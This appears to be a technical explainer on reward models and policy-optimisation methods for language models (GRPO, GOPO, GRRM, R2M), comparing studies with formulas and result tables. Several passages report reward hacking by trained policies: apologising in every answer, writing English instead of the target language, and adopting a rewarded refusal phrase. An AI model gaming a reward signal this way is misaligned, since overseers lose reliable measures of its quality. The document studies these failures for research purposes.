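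Suppose 1% of a policy's answers open with an apology and the reward model slightly overrates apologies. Best-of-4 can return an apology for at most 4% of prompts. Reinforcement learning can raise the share from 1% to 2%, then to 4%, until nearly every answer apologises. The reward model must then compare answers that all apologise, although few of its training pairs contained any apologies.

### From scores to advantages

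The advantage sets how far an update raises or lowers the probability of a response. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method from 2024, calculates the advantage without a value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

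Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) propose a different advantage in *GOPO*. They argue that a reward model trained on comparisons is more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), therefore uses only the order of the scores. If $\rho_i$ is the rank of response $i$, with 1 for the highest score, its advantage is

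$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

The advantages run from 2 to −2 in equal steps. The table compares the two methods for a group of four in which one score is much higher than the rest.

| Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.58 | −2.00 |
| 1.01 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| 1.02 | −0.57 | 0.67 |
| 5.00 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

GRPO gives the outlier the only positive advantage and pushes the other three responses down almost equally. Under GOPO, the outlier doesn't affect how the other three are treated, but a score difference of 0.01 decides whether training makes a response more or less likely. If the scorer's errors are larger than 0.01, that decision is close to random.

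GRPO already limits the outlier's own advantage. In a group of four, no standardised score can exceed $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, so raising the top score from 5 to 500 would change almost nothing. GOPO gives the outlier a larger advantage because its advantages are larger overall. Dividing them by 1.49 makes their mean square 1, as in GRPO, and reduces the top response's advantage to 1.34.

The two methods are also more alike than the contrast between sizes and ranks suggests, because GRPO keeps only the relative spacing of the scores within a group. Adding 5 to every score or halving every score leaves its advantages unchanged. Halving the scores doesn't strengthen the KL penalty either, because GRPO applies that penalty outside the advantage. Like the other method, GRPO turns near-ties into large differences when the whole group is nearly tied. If the last score in the table were 1.03 instead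 of 5.00, GRPO's advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

The four egg answers are a more typical group, with scores of 1.9 for D, 1.4 for B, 1.3 for C and −0.6 for A. GRPO gives them advantages of 0.95, 0.42, 0.32 and −1.68, and GOPO gives them 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. Although B and C contain the same advice, GOPO makes B more likely and C less likely. Both methods give the largest advantage to D, the wrong answer, because neither can correct the order.

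False differences between equal answers matter less if they are random. A response that outscores a share $u$ of the current policy's responses has on average $(G-1)(1-u)$ responses ranked above it in a group, so its expected GOPO advantage is

$$2 - 4(1-u) = 4u - 2$$

If B and C each score higher half the time, their expected advantages are equal, and the updates favouring one over the other cancel out over many groups. If the reward model consistently scored the shorter wording higher, the updates would accumulate towards that wording, however small the difference in score.

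The rank correction in *InfAlign* uses samples from the reference policy, whereas GOPO compares the current policy's responses with each other. Some response therefore always gets an advantage of 2, even when raising the score further no longer improves the answers.

### GOPO against GRPO

Choi, Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, chat and follow instructions. Each training step used eight responses to each of 128 prompts, and existing open reward models with about 8 billion parameters scored the responses. For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared the outputs of the GOPO and GRPO policies after the same number of training steps. It judged helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, and the response that won on most criteria won the comparison.

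The table summarises GOPO's win rates over eight or ten checkpoints per run and three sampling temperatures.

| Policy | Task | Average | Range | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Summaries | 0.55 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.56 |
| 1.7 billion | Chat | 0.51 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.52 |
| 4 billion | Summaries | 0.53 | 0.46–0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4 billion | Chat | 0.53 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.54 |
| 8 billion | Summaries | 0.57 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.56 |
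| 8 billion | Chat | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.57 |

GOPO usually won, but by a small margin, and 22 of the 168 individual win rates are below 0.5. Choi, Saha and colleagues say the final GOPO policy is guaranteed to at least tie with the GRPO policy whenever training stops, but these figures don't support a claim that strong.

GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward (the reward model's average score on held-out prompts) in about half as many steps. In five runs, GPT-5 compared this earlier GOPO policy with the final GRPO policy, and GOPO's win rates were between 0.50 and 0.53. The two methods' responses were therefore about equally good at the same score, which suggests that using ranks made training faster but didn't make a given score a better sign of quality.

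The speed may come partly from larger updates. The mean squared GOPO advantage is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 1.71 for groups of eight, compared with 1 for GRPO. Choi, Saha and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the random part of the gradient grows by the same factor. They also report that GOPO's KL divergence from the reference policy rises faster. A GRPO run with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would help to separate the effect of ranks from the effect of size, but the comparison doesn't include one.

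Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rises and then falls under reinforcement learning. After equal numbers of steps, GOPO is further along such a curve, which looks like an advantage before the peak but would do harm after it. To show that ranks resist overoptimisation, researchers would need to compare the methods at equal divergence and continue training well past the peak.

In the summarisation run with 4-billion-parameter policies, GOPO's win rate against GRPO averaged 0.56 over the first four of ten checkpoints and 0.50 over the last three. GRPO may have caught up, or GOPO may have passed its peak. The win rate can't distinguish these explanations because it compares two policies that are both changing.

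GOPO also did better than GRPO on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable rules. With the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, its best checkpoints scored higher than GRPO's and came earlier in training. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) reports a similar benefit in open-ended writing. Converting the scores of two reward models into ranks before GRPO used them improved results in most areas of a writing benchmark.

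### Judges that compare the whole group

GOPO ranks responses by the scores a reward model gave each one separately. Other systems have a language model compare the responses directly, partly because grading them one at a time produces many ties.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) measured this on a simulated landing task where the true reward was known. One judge gave 274 descriptions of the lander's situation a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9, so half of the pairs formed from its scores were ties. When the same judge ranked the descriptions as a group, only 2.7% of pairs were ties. Comparing was also more accurate than scoring for both judges, even when each tie counted as half right.

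GRPO compares each score with the mean of its group, so a group whose scores are all equal has no effect on the policy. In *GRRM*, a study of machine translation, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that judges often give several translations the same top grade despite clear differences in quality. Their Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM) reads the source text and all the candidate translations together. It writes a comparison, ranks the translations, and then gives each one a score consistent with the ranking.

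GRRM is built from a language model with 7 billion parameters. It was first trained on about 18,800 Chinese-English examples in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had compared two to four translations, then by reinforcement learning with rank accuracy as the reward. Two other models were trained from the same starting model. One is an ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer, and the other is a pointwise judge, which writes out its reasoning but reads one translation at a time.

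Finally, they used each scorer in GRPO to train a translation policy on ten languages. In the table, ranking accuracy is the average over human-rated translations and a set of difficult texts with idioms and slang. The other columns show how highly the language model gpt-oss-120b scored the trained policy's translations on standard tests.

| Reward in training | Ranking accuracy (%) | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
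|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Pointwise judge | 48.6 | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Bradley-Terry scorer | 62.1 | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| GRRM | 64.4 | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The policies trained with the pointwise judge and the Bradley-Terry scorer tended to write English when the task was to translate into another language. This didn't hurt translation into English, so scores for that direction rose as usual.

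The difference between GRRM and the Bradley-Terry scorer was barely visible in ranking tests. On human-rated translations from English, the Bradley-Terry scorer ordered 58.1% of the German pairs and 66.1% of the Russian pairs correctly, compared with 60.8% and 66.4% for GRRM. Those pairs came from existing translation systems, which presumably wrote in the right language. During training, the policy learned to produce a kind of response that the test pairs didn't cover.

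A random scorer would get 40.0% in these tests, because a pair counts as correct only if the scorer also predicts ties correctly. Giving equal grades to two unequal translations counts as an error, so the pointwise judge could score below chance on the difficult texts (38.4% against 44.7%) without preferring the worse translation.

Scoring each translation separately can also keep a policy from writing in the wrong language. Yang and colleagues ran GRPO with BLEURT as the reward, which compares each translation with a human one. The resulting policy scored 82.0 on the seven European languages, close to GRRM's 83.9. GRRM had a larger lead on the difficult texts, with 87.3 against 83.4 for Chinese to English and 84.4 against 81.9 for English to Chinese.

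GRRM's scores are still only relative. If all the translations were wrongly in English, GRRM would have to rank one first, and GRPO would make that translation more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding a measure of absolute quality.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) combines the two for reasoning about images. A program checks each answer, and a judge then sorts only the correct ones into tiers. Each answer gets one point for every answer in a lower tier and half a point for every other answer in its own tier. Its score is this total divided by the number of opponents. If A is best, B and C tie, and D is worst, they score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the average gives 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, and if all the answers tie, each ends up with zero.

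In the first example, this rule would put the scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 in one tier below 5.00. On GOPO's scale, the advantages would be 2 for the outlier and −0.67 for each of the others. The method removes the false distinctions that even spacing creates, provided the judge can identify ties. Ordinary reward models need a tie loss to learn to do this.

### The cost of comparisons

Comparing responses directly takes many judge calls. A group of eight has 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the response shown first, takes 56 calls per prompt. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long research answers, uses full pairwise comparison as a baseline and rewards each response with its share of wins. If the judge is consistent, that share contains the same information as a GOPO rank.

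Developers have tried several ways to use fewer calls:

- *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits each group into random pairs that don't overlap, which takes eight calls for eight responses. A pair counts as a tie when neither response wins in both orders, and tied responses drop out of the update. Among the winners, the shortest gets the largest reward.
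- *ArenaRL* (2026) uses tournaments to train agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools. The judge compares two attempts in both orders and reads the reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer. The study tests five tournament layouts that trade cost against the accuracy of the ranking.
- *RankBuffer* (2026) addresses two further costs of tournaments: each round has to wait for the previous one, and the results are usually thrown away. It keeps a buffer of judged responses, uses it to sort new ones roughly, and then settles the order among responses that are close together.

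A knockout tournament with eight responses needs only seven comparisons, or 14 calls if each pair is judged in both orders, but it doesn't produce a full ranking. The second-best response may lose to the winner in the first round and finish level with the worst. This does little harm in best-of-n, which needs only the winner, but GRPO and GOPO would lower the probability of a good response.

### Accurate scores with little variance

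Ranks and standardised scores both give every group with distinct scores an update of similar size. When training uses the scores directly, the size of the update depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model's scores for a policy's responses vary little, the RLHF objective is nearly flat around that policy, however accurate the scores are. Training is then extremely slow, and a less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can produce a better policy in the same time.

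A policy with two possible answers shows why. Suppose it writes the good answer with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number that training adjusts, and the good answer scores $\Delta$ more than the bad one. The slope of the expected score and the variance of the scores are

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \text{Var}(r) = p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

One scorer might be right on every prompt, with a gap of 0.01, while another is right on 90% of prompts, with a gap of 1. At $p = 0.5$, the first scorer's slope towards the good answer is 0.0025. The second's is 0.25 on 90% of prompts and −0.25 on the rest, an average of 0.2, so training with it initially improves the policy 80 times as fast. If training continues without a penalty, however, the first scorer leads to good answers on every prompt, while the second leads to bad answers on 10% of them.

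Variance also depends on the policy. With a gap of 1, the slope is 0.25 for a policy that produces the good answer half the time, but only 0.001 for one that produces it once in a thousand attempts. Razin and colleagues show more generally that a reward model that works well for one language model can give another a nearly flat objective, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. This may be one reason why, in the study by Malik and colleagues, reward models built from Llama Instruct selected good answers but hardly improved the Tulu policy in PPO. Confirming this would require measuring the variance.

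GRPO removes part of this problem. In the two-answer example, gaps of 0.01 and 1 give the same advantages. It doesn't help when the policy almost never writes a good answer. If one answer in a thousand is good, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no good answer. GRPO can also amplify noise. If the scorer's random error is larger than the real differences in a group, dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges both.

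### When one source of variance dominates

Higher reward variance speeds up learning only of whatever causes the variance. Developers often add several rewards together, and Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that GRPO then mainly optimises the reward with the largest variance. For example, if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of 5.1, and the advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with the higher-variance reward and 0.20 with the other.

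Three small language models were trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese. Their reward was the sum of a BLEURT score for accuracy and a formula's score for readability. The readability scores varied more than the BLEURT scores, so they had more influence on the total. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model began to give some answers in simple English, which scored as highly readable. Its average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini chose its translations over the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

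Standardising each reward separately before adding them fixes this by giving uncorrelated rewards equal influence. With this change, the Llama policy's win rate rose to 68.8%. Ranking the totals, as GOPO would do with a combined score, wouldn't fix the problem, because the reward with the wider spread would still decide most of the order. The same problem could occur within a single learned scorer if, for example, length changes its scores more than accuracy does.

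Standardising can reduce the effect of an extreme reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images with a deliberately bad reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. They compared GRPO with RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight contains the phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO.

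A judge model classed 48–53% of the GRPO policies' responses as exploiting the reward, compared with 67–68% for RLOO. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's standardisation of rewards. But the refusal phrase earns the highest reward under either method, and GRPO raised the reward more slowly, so part of its advantage may be that it had moved less far towards the same bad solution after the same amount of training.

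### Updating the scorer with the policy

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a failure of this kind with a learned scorer in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Their reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy exploited this until the reinforcement learning run collapsed. They present the case as an illustration and give no measurements, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often or how quickly.

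They attribute such failures to a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes. Retraining the whole reward model at every step would cost too much, so their method, R2M, updates a small part of it:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and the system saves the policy's internal representations of them.
2. An added layer combines these with the reward model's own representation, which always keeps at least 60–70% of the weight, and the reward model scores each response.
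3. The scores update the policy.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt become a new training pair, with the higher one as the chosen response. The pairs update the added layer and the final scoring layer.

No person or outside judge labels the new pairs, so the method cannot directly detect when the top response is bad. In the egg example, D, the wrong answer, would be the chosen response and A the rejected one. If an apology has the highest score, the update trains the scorer to rate apologies even higher. Huang, Xia and colleagues did not test whether R2M prevents the collapse they describe.

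R2M did improve results in ordinary use. With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, from 29.5% to 35.6%. When a smaller policy summarised Reddit posts, its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 75.2% to 81.0%.

The scorer's accuracy on 1,024 held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, which is surprising for a scorer trained on its own choices. Huang, Xia and colleagues attribute the rise to information about quality in the policy's internal representations, and their control runs fit that explanation. Replacing the representations with random noise removed most of the gain in the chat test. Retraining only the scoring layer on the reward model's original scores, without the representations, lowered the win rate for summaries to 67.0%, below the result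 with a fixed scorer.

The held-out comparisons did not include the trained policy's own late responses, which are the most likely to exploit the scorer. R2M also moved the policy further from the reference policy. The higher final win rates show that the extra movement helped up to that point, but they don't show where the true reward would peak. The scorer's rising ratings can't show this either, because the scorer changes during training.

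R2M also treats the gaps between scores in the opposite way to GOPO. Late in training, the responses in a group become alike and their scores draw together, so Huang, Xia and colleagues add a term to the loss that is meant to spread them out. It standardises the scores, turns them into probabilities $p_j$ proportional to $e^{z_j}$, where $z_j$ is the standardised score, and penalises the entropy

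$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Widening all the gaps by the same factor doesn't change this penalty, because the scores are standardised first. The penalty falls when one response stands out from the rest, from 1.01 for four evenly spaced scores to 0.79 for the scores 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 5.00. R2M therefore trains the scorer towards the uneven pattern that GOPO removes, yet both methods had better reported results than ordinary GRPO. Leaving the penalty out of R2M lowered the length-adjusted win rate by 2.2 points in a test with RLOO.

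Collecting new human comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did every week, is slower and more expensive than R2M. But if the policy starts to apologise in every answer, people can rate those answers as worse, and the next reward model can learn from a judgement the old one could not have supplied.
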